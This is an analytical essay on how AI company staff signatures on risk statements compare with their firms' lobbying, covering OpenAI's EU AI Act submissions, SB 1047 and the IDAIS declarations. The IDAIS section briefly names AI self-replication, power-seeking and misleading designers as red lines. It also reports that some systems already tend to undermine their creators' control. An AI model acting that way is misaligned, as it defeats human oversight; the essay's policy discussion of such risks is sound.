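# AI company employees who sign international risk statements while their employers lobby the other way

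## Staff signatures, company positions and foreign observers

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Three weeks later Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents from 2022 in which OpenAI urged European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as "high risk", a class with heavy legal duties under the EU's AI Act. An official in Brussels or Beijing who learns of both has to decide whether the signature is evidence of what OpenAI would accept or only of Altman's own views.

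A handful of frontier companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, executives and staff at these firms have signed a series of public statements about the dangers of AI, while the firms have pursued their own policies in Washington, Brussels and the US states. Here, a "company position" is what a firm asks of governments in lobbying, formal submissions, testimony or published policy. A "staff signature" is the name of a current employee on a public statement, given in a personal capacity. A "corporate endorsement" is a declaration of support for the statement by the company itself.

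A company can hold more than one position at a time. In the same month as the extinction statement, Altman told the US Congress that he favoured a government agency with the power to license the most powerful AI systems. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had sent EU officials a paper in which it argued for lighter regulation.

### The statements

The series begins in March 2023 with an open letter calling for a pause, which Kahn (2023) covered in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign open letter*. TIME observed that the most powerful people at the AI companies did not sign it. They then signed the extinction statement, which proposes no measures.

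Later texts are more specific. In March 2024, scientists at the second International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing called for red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that an agreement would prohibit outright. The hosts announced the meeting under the title *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The Global Call for AI Red Lines took up the idea in September 2025. A statement the next month opposed superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nolan (2025) reported its launch in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI labs*, and Hardin (2026) gives the wording in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*.

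Employees addressed their own companies in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and in a letter in early 2026. In July 2026, staff at several firms published *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast companies and countries develop the most advanced AI.

| Date | Statement | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter, as Kahn reported it | A six-month pause in the development of more powerful AI |
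| May 2023 | *Statement on AI Risk*, Center for AI Safety | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction from AI |
| March 2024 | Beijing statement, IDAIS | Red lines in AI development |
| June 2024 | *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | An end to company agreements that forbid criticism about risk |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | An international agreement on red lines, with enforcement, by the end of 2026 |
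| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement, with text in Hardin | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support |
| Early 2026 | Letter by Google and OpenAI staff, as described by the Global Call for AI Red Lines | Company limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | US support for an international effort to build the tools for pacing |

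### Who signs

A chief executive decides, or at least approves, what the company asks of governments, so when Altman or Anthropic's Dario Amodei signs a risk statement, an observer can fairly ask why the company's position does not already match it. The question would be unfair to a research engineer, who has no say over the company's lobbying.

Several kinds of signatories fall between these groups, and their influence is harder to judge from outside. Co-founders may run a department or have little to do with daily decisions. Wojciech Zaremba signed in 2023 and 2025 as a co-founder of OpenAI, and in 2026 as head of AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation. Senior executives have authority, but often over areas other than company policy. Jason Clinton, who signed the red-lines call, is Anthropic's chief information security officer. The signatories closest to company policy may be people a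 foreign reader would overlook. In 2023 they included Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, and Jade Leung, its governance lead.

Job titles are a poor guide to seniority. "Member of Technical Staff" is a common title at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the 2026 petition lists it for Mike Krieger, who co-founded Instagram, as well as for many ordinary engineers. The signatories also include a recruiter and a public-sector account executive, so an "AI company employee" does not always work on the models.

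Some employees sign anonymously. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the petition's list saved on 28 July 2026, contains 1,134 signatories. Of these, 267, nearly a quarter, are anonymous, and the public sees only their employer.

Former employees' signatures are not staff signatures in the sense used here, though press accounts often count current and former staff together. William Saunders, for example, had already resigned from OpenAI when he testified to the US Senate in September 2024 and appended the *Right to Warn* letter to his testimony (Saunders, 2024). He can report on OpenAI as it was when he left.

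Signatories also change employers. John Schulman is listed in 2023 as a co-founder of OpenAI and in 2026 as chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Dawn Song signed the extinction statement as a Berkeley professor and the pacing petition as a vice president at Meta. Dan Mossing was at OpenAI when he signed the red-lines call and at Anthropic by the time of the petition. A rise in the number of signatories from Meta or Anthropic may therefore reflect recruitment more than any change of mind inside the company.

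### "In a personal capacity"

An employee who signs in a personal capacity does not commit the employer, which need not have approved the text. The pacing petition's organisers state on its website that signatories' comments "do not necessarily represent any company's views".

The organisers still print the company names because few readers outside the field know who Fabien Roger or Leo Gao is, and "Anthropic" or "OpenAI" after the name shows that the person works where the systems are built. Company names also make for better publicity. The press release for the red-lines call, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), has a line naming industry leaders, each with his company. The organisers thus gain some of the company's authority, even though the signatory disclaims it. A reader who finds the list in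 translation or in a news summary may well see the company name without the disclaimer.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines let organisations sign separately from individuals. Z.ai, a Chinese developer of AI models, signed as a company, and its founder Jie Tang also signed as an individual. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed as individuals, but none of those three companies is on the list of organisations.

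The same rule applies to donations. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had been the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political action committee (a US campaign-funding body) that lobbies for policies the AI industry likes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed both the red-lines call and the pacing petition. Anyone who treats Brockman's donations as OpenAI's real position but Pachocki's signatures as a private opinion needs a reason based on the company's own conduct. One such reason might be that OpenAI's lobbyists ask for the same things as the committee.

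### Three ways to read a signature

An observer may take a staff signature as evidence of what the company believes. The people who build the systems see them first, and if many of them are worried, the leadership probably hears about it and may agree. In that case, the company's position should follow the signatures within months. The company would endorse the statement, then repeat the statement's request in submissions to governments, and eventually back a particular law or treaty clause that would bind the company itself.

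A foreign observer may instead read a staff signature as dissent, a public act by employees against their employer's position. *A Right to Warn* is the clearest example. The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, six of them anonymously, and quoted their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns in public. If a signature is dissent, the company would probably stay silent or disagree, and keep lobbying as before. Some signatories would probably leave, and the company might tighten its rules on what staff can say, or loosen them under pressure.

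The remaining possibility is that the signature is part of the company's own messaging. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* makes this case from Europe about the 2023 statement, and argues that talk of extinction drew policymakers away from proven harms and towards voluntary rules. This could be true without a secret agreement among the chief executives, which AlgorithmWatch thinks unlikely. It could also be true if the signatories are sincere, since a company can make good use of what its staff believe. An observer who suspects messaging would look for company involvement in the drafting, signatures from senior executives, and quick praise from the press office. The observer would also expect the statement to ask for action from governments or the whole industry at some later date, while the company kept opposing laws that might bind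 it sooner.

The pacing petition shows how hard it is to choose among these. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI then issued a supportive statement, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic told CNN it was glad to see broad agreement, in a report 6abc published as *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown in AI development*. Meta declined to comment.

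An observer would expect such endorsements equally whether the firms believe the petition or find it useful. The endorsements count against the idea that the signatures show dissent at OpenAI and Anthropic, but they do little to distinguish between the other two explanations. Only the companies' later conduct could do that, by showing whether they ask for something binding that would make them lose money or position.

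The answer may also differ between signatories. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race, which goes well beyond his employer's "at some point in the future". The Decoder also noticed differences among the published comments and concluded that the signatories do not agree with each other.

### When a signature and a lobbying position conflict

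A staff member's signature can be compared with the employer's lobbying by asking whether the employer could get what it lobbies for while the signatory gets what the statement calls for. The two positions are in direct conflict if one outcome rules out the other, in tension if both could happen but one would make the other harder to reach, and compatible if neither stands in the other's way. This test is fairer than the newspaper habit of putting a signature next to a lobbying document and letting the reader conclude that someone is a hypocrite.

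An employee's signature on a risk statement can be compatible with her employer's lobbying. Suppose an engineer, Ana, signs a statement saying that AI might end humanity and that governments should make preventing this a priority. Her employer is lobbying against a state bill that would require a yearly licence for any software that sorts job applications. If the bill failed, governments could still address extinction risk. Ana might oppose the bill herself because she thinks it would keep regulators busy with the wrong software.

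If Ana's employer asks its government to keep advanced chips from a rival country while Ana signs a call for a treaty with that country, the two requests are in tension. Governments do negotiate with rivals they are sanctioning, so both could succeed, but the chip ban makes the treaty harder to get. If Ana instead signs a call to prohibit a certain kind of system and her employer asks for public money to build it, they can't both get what they want.

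The test favors vague statements. A text that names no measure can hardly conflict directly with any lobbying position, so calling it "compatible" is weak praise. The comparison is also fair only between positions held at the same time. OpenAI's spokesperson made this point to Perrigo about the 2022 paper, saying that the AI Act had "evolved substantially" since then.

### Cheap and costly signals

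Even a signature that matches the company's position may tell an outsider little about whether the signer means it. An act is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that sincere people are more willing to do it than insincere people. The extinction statement did not oblige its signatories to do anything, so a chief executive who believed none of it could have signed as easily as one who believed all of it. Altman's signature therefore does not settle whether he was sincere.

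Saunders gave up more by resigning. He told the Senate that he left because he had "lost faith" that OpenAI would by itself make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI at least as capable as humans. His resignation is some evidence that he meant this, because someone who trusted the company would have had less reason to leave, although people also resign for other reasons, such as a better offer.

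For employees who stay, the risk of signing depends on how their employer is likely to react. An OpenAI researcher who signed the pacing petition in July 2026 was supporting a text that the company had helped to word. The petition also did not ask any firm to slow down alone. Fortune (2026) described a scheme that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time, so signatories were not asking their employer to give up its competitive position.

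Two years earlier, shortly before *A Right to Warn* appeared, Altman had said he was embarrassed that OpenAI's agreements with its staff could have let the company take back vested equity, meaning shares that employees had already earned. According to TechRepublic, every current OpenAI employee who signed that letter did so anonymously. They seem to have thought it was risky to give their names, but anonymity removed most of the risk that would have made their signatures informative. The 267 anonymous entries in the 2026 petition are harder to explain, because the two companies with the most signatories had welcomed it. Those signatories may have feared their employers or wanted to stay out of the newspapers.

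## 2023–2024: the extinction-risk statement and lobbying on the first AI laws

The 2023 extinction statement is 22 words long. It proposes no measures, sets no deadline and does not specify whether governments, companies or researchers should act.

The Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco non-profit that published the sentence on 30 May, kept it short on purpose. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, reports that its director, Dan Hendrycks, thought a longer text can bury its main message and that "people might object to small details". Hendrycks hoped that others would then work out the policies. He went further in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), saying that the risk "will require global action" and pointing to cooperation on nuclear weapons. The signatories signed only the sentence, so the call for international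 action that many readers associate with it comes from Hendrycks.

### Why leaders who avoided the pause letter could sign

The pause letter of March 2023 was far more demanding. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published it, dates it to 22 March and counts 31,810 signatures. Its signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. An OpenAI executive who signed would have had to halt the company's next model or explain why not. Rivals could have spent the six months catching up with GPT-4 without breaking the pause.

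Altman objected that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer remarked that the 22-word extinction statement hardly has more nuance, and suspected that it appealed to the leaders because its lack of detail let them advertise the power of their technology without limiting what they might do with it later. But TIME reported that many critics thought the pause implausible, so a leader who sincerely feared extinction could also have rejected the pause as unworkable and still signed the statement.

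### The signatories by rank

The New York Times (2023) reported more than 350 signatories at launch. Most were academics, but the companies were well represented. The table below counts signatories from four of these companies on the Center for AI Safety's list, using the job titles printed there. The breakdown by rank comes from an October 2024 copy of the list, and the last column comes from a copy saved the day after the launch.

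| Company | Executives and founders | Directors, heads and team leads | Other staff | Total, October 2024 | Total, 31 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 4 | 19 | 29 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 10 | 50 | 64 | 33 |
| Anthropic | 6 | 4 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Microsoft | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

These figures leave out Adam D'Angelo, an OpenAI board member who ran another company, and Google staff outside DeepMind, but include academics with a second post at one of the companies. The ranks are approximate. The October 2024 totals do not match that month's workforce, because the list still showed Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders at OpenAI after all three had left.

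OpenAI's signatories at launch included Altman, its chief technology officer Mira Murati and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Of the 60 people from the four companies who had signed by 31 May, 16 were executives or founders. Of the 54 who signed later, only two were: Wojciech Zaremba and Srinivas Narayanan, OpenAI's vice president of engineering. An OpenAI engineer who signed that summer was therefore publicly agreeing with her chief executive and had little reason to worry about the company's reaction.

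Meta's leaders did not sign the statement, and at first neither did its staff. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had already dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. By October 2024, two people from Meta had signed, a research scientist and a director of marketing science. Meta's researchers may not have wanted to contradict LeCun, but it is at least as likely that he had persuaded his colleagues or that people who worried about extinction preferred to work elsewhere.

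Either way, staff at each company had largely signed or stayed away with their leaders, so it is hard to read the 2023 signatures as dissent. This pattern also did nothing to ease the suspicion that the warning was a marketing ploy, which the Los Angeles Times (2023) raised at the launch. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, wanted people to worry about the harm that companies were already doing "in the name of 'A.I.'". Hendrycks answered such criticism by saying that societies can manage several risks at once.

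### What OpenAI asked of the European Union

European legislators were then working on the AI Act, the draft of which sorted AI systems largely by use. A system that screened job applicants, for example, would be "high risk", and its provider would have to meet requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly, because a customer can use the same model to write a poem or rank applicants.

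Perrigo obtained the European Commission's records of its dealings with OpenAI through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022 and said they were concerned that the Act would class general-purpose systems as high risk. A Commission source who knew about the meeting recalled that the employees described their efforts to reduce risks but did not say what good regulation would look like.

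OpenAI gave a fuller answer in September, in a seven-page white paper for Commission and Council officials. GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was "not a high-risk system" by itself, the company argued, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI described its own precautions, such as a ban on generating images of specific individuals, and called its approach "industry-leading". It then asked for several changes to the draft:

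- Legislators should drop an amendment that would have made a system high risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. OpenAI thought a duty to label such content was enough.
- Some uses in education and employment should be exempt, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to select from or writing job descriptions.
- Providers should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.

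The European Parliament approved its version of the Act on 14 June 2023, and much of it suited OpenAI. It dropped the amendment on human-looking content and earlier wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high risk. It put "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large quantities of data, in a separate category with a shorter list of duties. Providers would have to assess risks, prevent the generation of illegal content and disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material. The text also exempted systems that merely assist human decisions, an exemption that Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, said "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Perrigo calls this version the final text, but Parliament still had to negotiate with the member states, and the EU did not adopt the law until 2024.

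Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group, said of OpenAI, "They got what they asked for." She was largely right about the result, but it is less clear how much of it OpenAI caused. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on the makers of general-purpose systems, and both had far more influence in Brussels than OpenAI did in 2022.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Perrigo that European policymakers had asked for the white paper and that the company supported the EU's aim of safe AI. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had backed the late addition of the foundation-model category. The spokesperson fairly pointed out that the Act had changed since 2022, and OpenAI had written the paper before it released ChatGPT. But in May 2023 Altman told reporters in London that he still had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe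 if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the warning.

### Hypocrisy, or two different risks?

Leufer accused OpenAI of hypocrisy. He told Perrigo that the company asks politicians to regulate it and boasts about its safety measures, but refuses when legislators offer to make those measures a legal minimum.

OpenAI's best defence is that the statement and the law dealt with different risks. The high-risk class was mainly meant to protect people from systems that might wrongly reject their job application or mismark their exam. Someone could think GPT-3 harmless in a recruitment office and still fear what its successors might do in ten years. Altman's proposal for a licensing agency fits this view, since the agency would have covered only the most powerful systems.

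The defence works better for Altman in 2023 than for OpenAI in 2022. In the white paper, the company objected to wording that might capture "all our general purpose AI systems" by default. GPT-3's successors would also be general-purpose systems, including any that might one day pose the kind of danger described in the statement. If OpenAI had worried only that the rules targeted the wrong systems, it could have proposed tougher duties for the most capable models. In Perrigo's account, it instead offered its own precautions as a reason for exemption.

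Even so, the two positions are compatible. The EU could leave general-purpose models out of the high-risk class and still treat extinction as a priority, and Parliament's proposal to make developers assess the risks of foundation models was arguably closer to the statement's concern than anything OpenAI had opposed. Altman's calls for global regulation that spring were harder to reconcile with his remark about leaving Europe, because governments find it harder to regulate a company that might withdraw. A law aimed at catastrophic harm from the most powerful models would be a better test of the defence. If OpenAI had objected only to rules about the wrong risk, it should have found such a law much easier to accept.

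### The "right to warn" letter

By the summer of 2024, some of Altman's fellow signatories were criticising his company. Leike and Sutskever had left OpenAI, where they had jointly led work on controlling future superintelligent systems. VentureBeat reported that their departures had added to concerns about the company's safety policies.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* followed on 4 June. Eleven of its 13 signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Eight were former employees and five were current. Four of the current employees, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously, and only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed by name.

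Five of the seven named signatories are also listed on the extinction statement: Kokotajlo, Saunders, Nanda, Carroll Wainwright and Ramana Kumar. Their view of the danger had not changed, and in the new letter they noted that AI companies acknowledge it too. But they argued that the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The dispute was now about whether the public could trust the companies to report the risk, rather than whether the risk existed.

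The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles. A company should not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding vested benefits. It should set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It should support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets. It should not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, staff should use it before publishing.

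They also explained that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct and many of the risks in question were not yet regulated. An employee who believed her company was about to release a dangerous model might have nothing illegal to report.

In response, OpenAI pointed to an anonymous integrity hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee, according to The Decoder. The hotline partly met the second principle, but the signatories had also wanted a channel to regulators and to an independent body. The committee was a weaker answer because OpenAI had announced it a week before the letter appeared, and because Altman was a member, so an employee's complaint about the leadership would have gone to a committee that included him.

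The signatories objected to OpenAI's rules for its own staff and did not ask any government for a law. A foreign official could have learned from what they signed that some insiders distrusted OpenAI's internal checks, but would have learned much less about whether they would support a treaty or a particular regulation.

### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 gave employees a specific bill to support. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024, and the state Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive and powerful AI systems to test whether their models could enable attacks on public infrastructure or other severe harms. According to The Markup (2024), legislators added whistleblower protections after insiders complained that they felt muzzled.

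OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that Washington should regulate AI to spare companies a confusing patchwork of state laws and that the bill could drive businesses out of California, according to Fortune (2024). The argument for federal rules was at least consistent with Altman's call for a national licensing agency. But Congress had not created one, so a veto would leave developers of the most powerful models without the duties in the bill. Wiener also argued that his bill matched safety commitments that OpenAI and other companies had already made voluntarily. If he was right, OpenAI was opposing legal enforcement of its own promises, as Leufer had accused it of doing in Brussels.

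The defence of OpenAI's European lobbying seemed to allow for laws like SB 1047, but OpenAI opposed the bill. This weakens the defence without refuting it, because a person can fear catastrophe and still think a particular bill is badly written. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, opposed SB 1047, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known signatories of the extinction statement, supported it. OpenAI's preference for federal rules is less convincing because the company did not keep to it. By 2025, Altman was telling Congress that requiring government approval for AI systems would be "disastrous", as the Future of Life Institute noted in its review of the companies' public statements.

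On 22 August, former OpenAI employees wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they explained that they had joined OpenAI to make its powerful systems safe. They criticised the company for lobbying against the bill, citing the extinction statement and Altman's Senate testimony, both from 2023.

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies sent Newsom their *Request for Veto* (2024) on 6 September. They agreed that efforts to regulate for AI safety were "critical", a concession as non-committal as the extinction statement, but objected to almost everything in the bill: its "unrealistic guarantees", its liability for developers who were not at fault, its checks on customers and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

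Three days later, current and former employees of the AI companies published a letter supporting the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports around 120 signatories. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gives 113, of whom 37 worked for companies that opposed the bill, according to a count by the San Francisco Standard. The higher total may include people who signed a little later.

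| Employer | Position on SB 1047 | Current staff who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google opposed it | 19 |
| OpenAI | Opposed | 15 |
| Meta | Opposed | 3 |
| Anthropic | Considered it good on balance | Included co-founder Chris Olah |
| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, supported it | Included head of legal Rob Keele |

The word "rebel" in Tech.co's headline therefore describes about a third of the signatories. The others had already left these companies or worked somewhere that did not oppose the bill. Olah, for example, was not defying Anthropic, and Keele agreed with Musk about the bill.

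The 37 wanted Newsom to sign the bill by 30 September, in direct conflict with their employers, who wanted him to veto it. They were a small minority of their colleagues. Google DeepMind had roughly 2,600 employees in mid-2024, so its 19 signatories were less than 1% of its staff. Many of the rest may have agreed and kept quiet, or had no opinion on a state bill.

The letter was also more informative than the 2023 statement because it made a claim that people who build and test frontier models can judge better than most legislators can. The signatories wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. This undercut the idea that the bill demanded the impossible, but it did not settle the matter. The Chamber's complaint was about guarantees, and a company can test a model for dangerous abilities without being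 able to guarantee that it has none.

### Signing against the employer

In 2023, employees who signed the extinction-risk statement were joining their chief executives, who had signed it too. A year later, an OpenAI or Google DeepMind employee who supported SB 1047 was publicly asking California's governor to sign a bill their employer opposed. We might expect such employees to be harder to find and less willing to give their names, and the 2024 letters partly support this. The best-known supporters Axios and Tech.co named were Hinton, Leike, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Olah and Keele, none of whom worked for a company that opposed the bill. Some signatories were anonymous, as on the "right to warn" letter.

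Former employees are prominent in both 2024 letters because they no longer depend on the company for a salary or a promotion. The 37 current employees had fresher knowledge and more to lose, so their signatures are stronger evidence of real concern, but they are poor evidence of what their colleagues thought or what their companies would accept. OpenAI's arguments against SB 1047 were a better guide to whether it would support binding rules than the signatures of the 15 employees who disagreed with those arguments.

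Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Californian legislators later wrote another bill, which required frontier developers to report serious incidents. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the new bill also protected employees who report certain risks, including risks that don't necessarily involve breaking the law.

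## 2023–2025: declarations signed with Chinese scientists

Between 2023 and 2025, Chinese and Western scientists signed four joint declarations asking governments for international rules on AI. In the same period, AI company employees wrote to California's governor in support of SB 1047. The declarations carry 106 signatures. Only one signatory was listed as a current employee of a US frontier company, and he signed two of the declarations.

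### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The declarations come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of invitation-only meetings. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, convened the first one. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu, joined them as convenors. The Safe AI Forum, a small organisation founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, supports the series. It takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page by the research non-profit FAR.AI.

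IDAIS is a track II dialogue, meaning a meeting of experts from rival states who do not formally represent their governments. The participants can discuss ideas that a diplomat would have to clear with their government first, but no government has to act on what they sign. The organisers try to make up for this by taking each text to people with power. In Beijing, the scientists spent their second day with senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the hosts' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

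Some of the Chinese participants are already well known to officials. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Both signed three of the four declarations.

### What the scientists asked for

The first group met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley, published their text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level, monitor large data centres and subject frontier developers to independent audits. They also wanted red lines. Operators would have to immediately shut down every copy of a system that crossed one, and developers would have to satisfy regulators in advance that their systems would not do so.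 The signatories asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

The Ditchley group did not say what the red lines should be. The Beijing group did so in March 2024, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They proposed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
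- take actions to unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction;
- autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

To enforce these lines, each country would adopt matching rules, and its access to global markets would depend on an international audit of those rules. The plan would therefore put pressure on Washington and Beijing as well as companies. The signatories also repeated the request for a third of research budgets.

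IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from its Venice meeting in September 2024, proposed an international body through which national authorities would agree on incident reporting and emergency plans. Developers of the most capable models would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. The signatories also called for research on verification, so that one state could eventually check another's claims about its AI systems. They dropped the one-third figure and asked instead for research funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development.

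The Venice group also called on states to cooperate on safety and keep that separate from their competition over capabilities. A government could accept this and still try to stay ahead of its rival. Lobbying for an American lead is therefore easier to reconcile with the Venice text than it would be with a demand to end the race.

The signatories in Shanghai in July 2025 asked for mandatory safety evaluations and monitoring by developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier declarations had placed the danger largely in the future, while the Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems already show a tendency to undermine their creators' control. A fifth meeting, in London in 2026, dealt with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua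 experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

### The people on the lists

The table below counts the names and affiliations in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

| Declaration | Signatories | Current employees of US frontier companies | Executives of Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
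| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 0 | 4 |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 1 | 1 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 1 | 2 |

The American company employee is Sam Bowman, a member of technical staff at Anthropic, who signed in Venice and Shanghai. He is also an associate professor at New York University, so the organisers may have invited him as an academic. Dan Hendrycks signed in Shanghai as director of the Center for AI Safety. He is also listed as an adviser to xAI, which does not make him an employee. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed three times, had left Google in May 2023. Most of the others are professors, heads of state-backed research institutes or staff of non-profits.

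Chinese executives signed more often than American employees. In Beijing they included Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, signed in Venice, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the model developer Stepfun, signed in Shanghai. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, notes that two months after the Beijing meeting Zhipu itself became the first Chinese company to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges that leading developers made at a summit in Seoul.

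The count of American employees could be slightly too low because a professor who also works at a company may list only the university. Dawn Song signed the Ditchley and Beijing declarations as a Berkeley professor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) again lists her only under Berkeley, although she was at Meta when she signed the pacing petition that month.

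### Why so few American employees signed

Roughly one in six of the extinction statement's original signers worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Microsoft. At that rate, the IDAIS lists would contain about 18 signatures from their employees.

The most likely reason for the gap is that hundreds of people could join the extinction statement by email, while IDAIS was a small meeting for invited senior scientists. An organiser with 30 seats who wants scientists such as Bengio, Hinton and Yao has little room for company engineers. The Safe AI Forum's refusal of money from AI labs also suggests that it wanted some distance from them.

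But the organisers had no objection to industry as such, since they welcomed executives from Zhipu and ByteDance. This is odd, because Sheehan observes that technology executives often dominate AI policy debates in the United States, while academics have more influence in China. A dialogue that wanted to influence both governments would have had more use for an OpenAI executive than for one from ByteDance. The organisers may have invited American executives who declined, since the lists show only who accepted.

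Employers may also have discouraged their staff from signing. An employee who signed the Ditchley or Beijing statement would have been asking her own company to register its models and spend a third of its research budget on safety, whereas the extinction statement made no such demands. The Venice statement, which Bowman signed, left out the one-third figure but still called for model registration and for auditors to have access to developers' staff, systems and records. It also suggested that states could require independent experts to approve a safety case before further training. Given these demands, the missing figure is weak evidence that Anthropic had waited for a less demanding text. Bowman's signature does show that Anthropic did not effectively forbid its staff to take part.

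Legal and security worries are another plausible explanation. A company might fear that an employee would reveal trade secrets, breach US export rules or have a laptop searched on a trip to China. If this were the main obstacle, we would expect more American employees at the European meetings than at the Chinese ones, but there was one signature in each region. Two signatures are too few to settle the matter, but OpenAI and Anthropic had also sent people to meet Chinese experts before the first declaration.

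A foreign government can therefore infer very little about what American employees think from how few of them signed. But because so few did, anyone who cites the IDAIS declarations as the view of "American AI scientists" is citing professors, who have no control over OpenAI's or Google's lobbying.

### The Geneva talks

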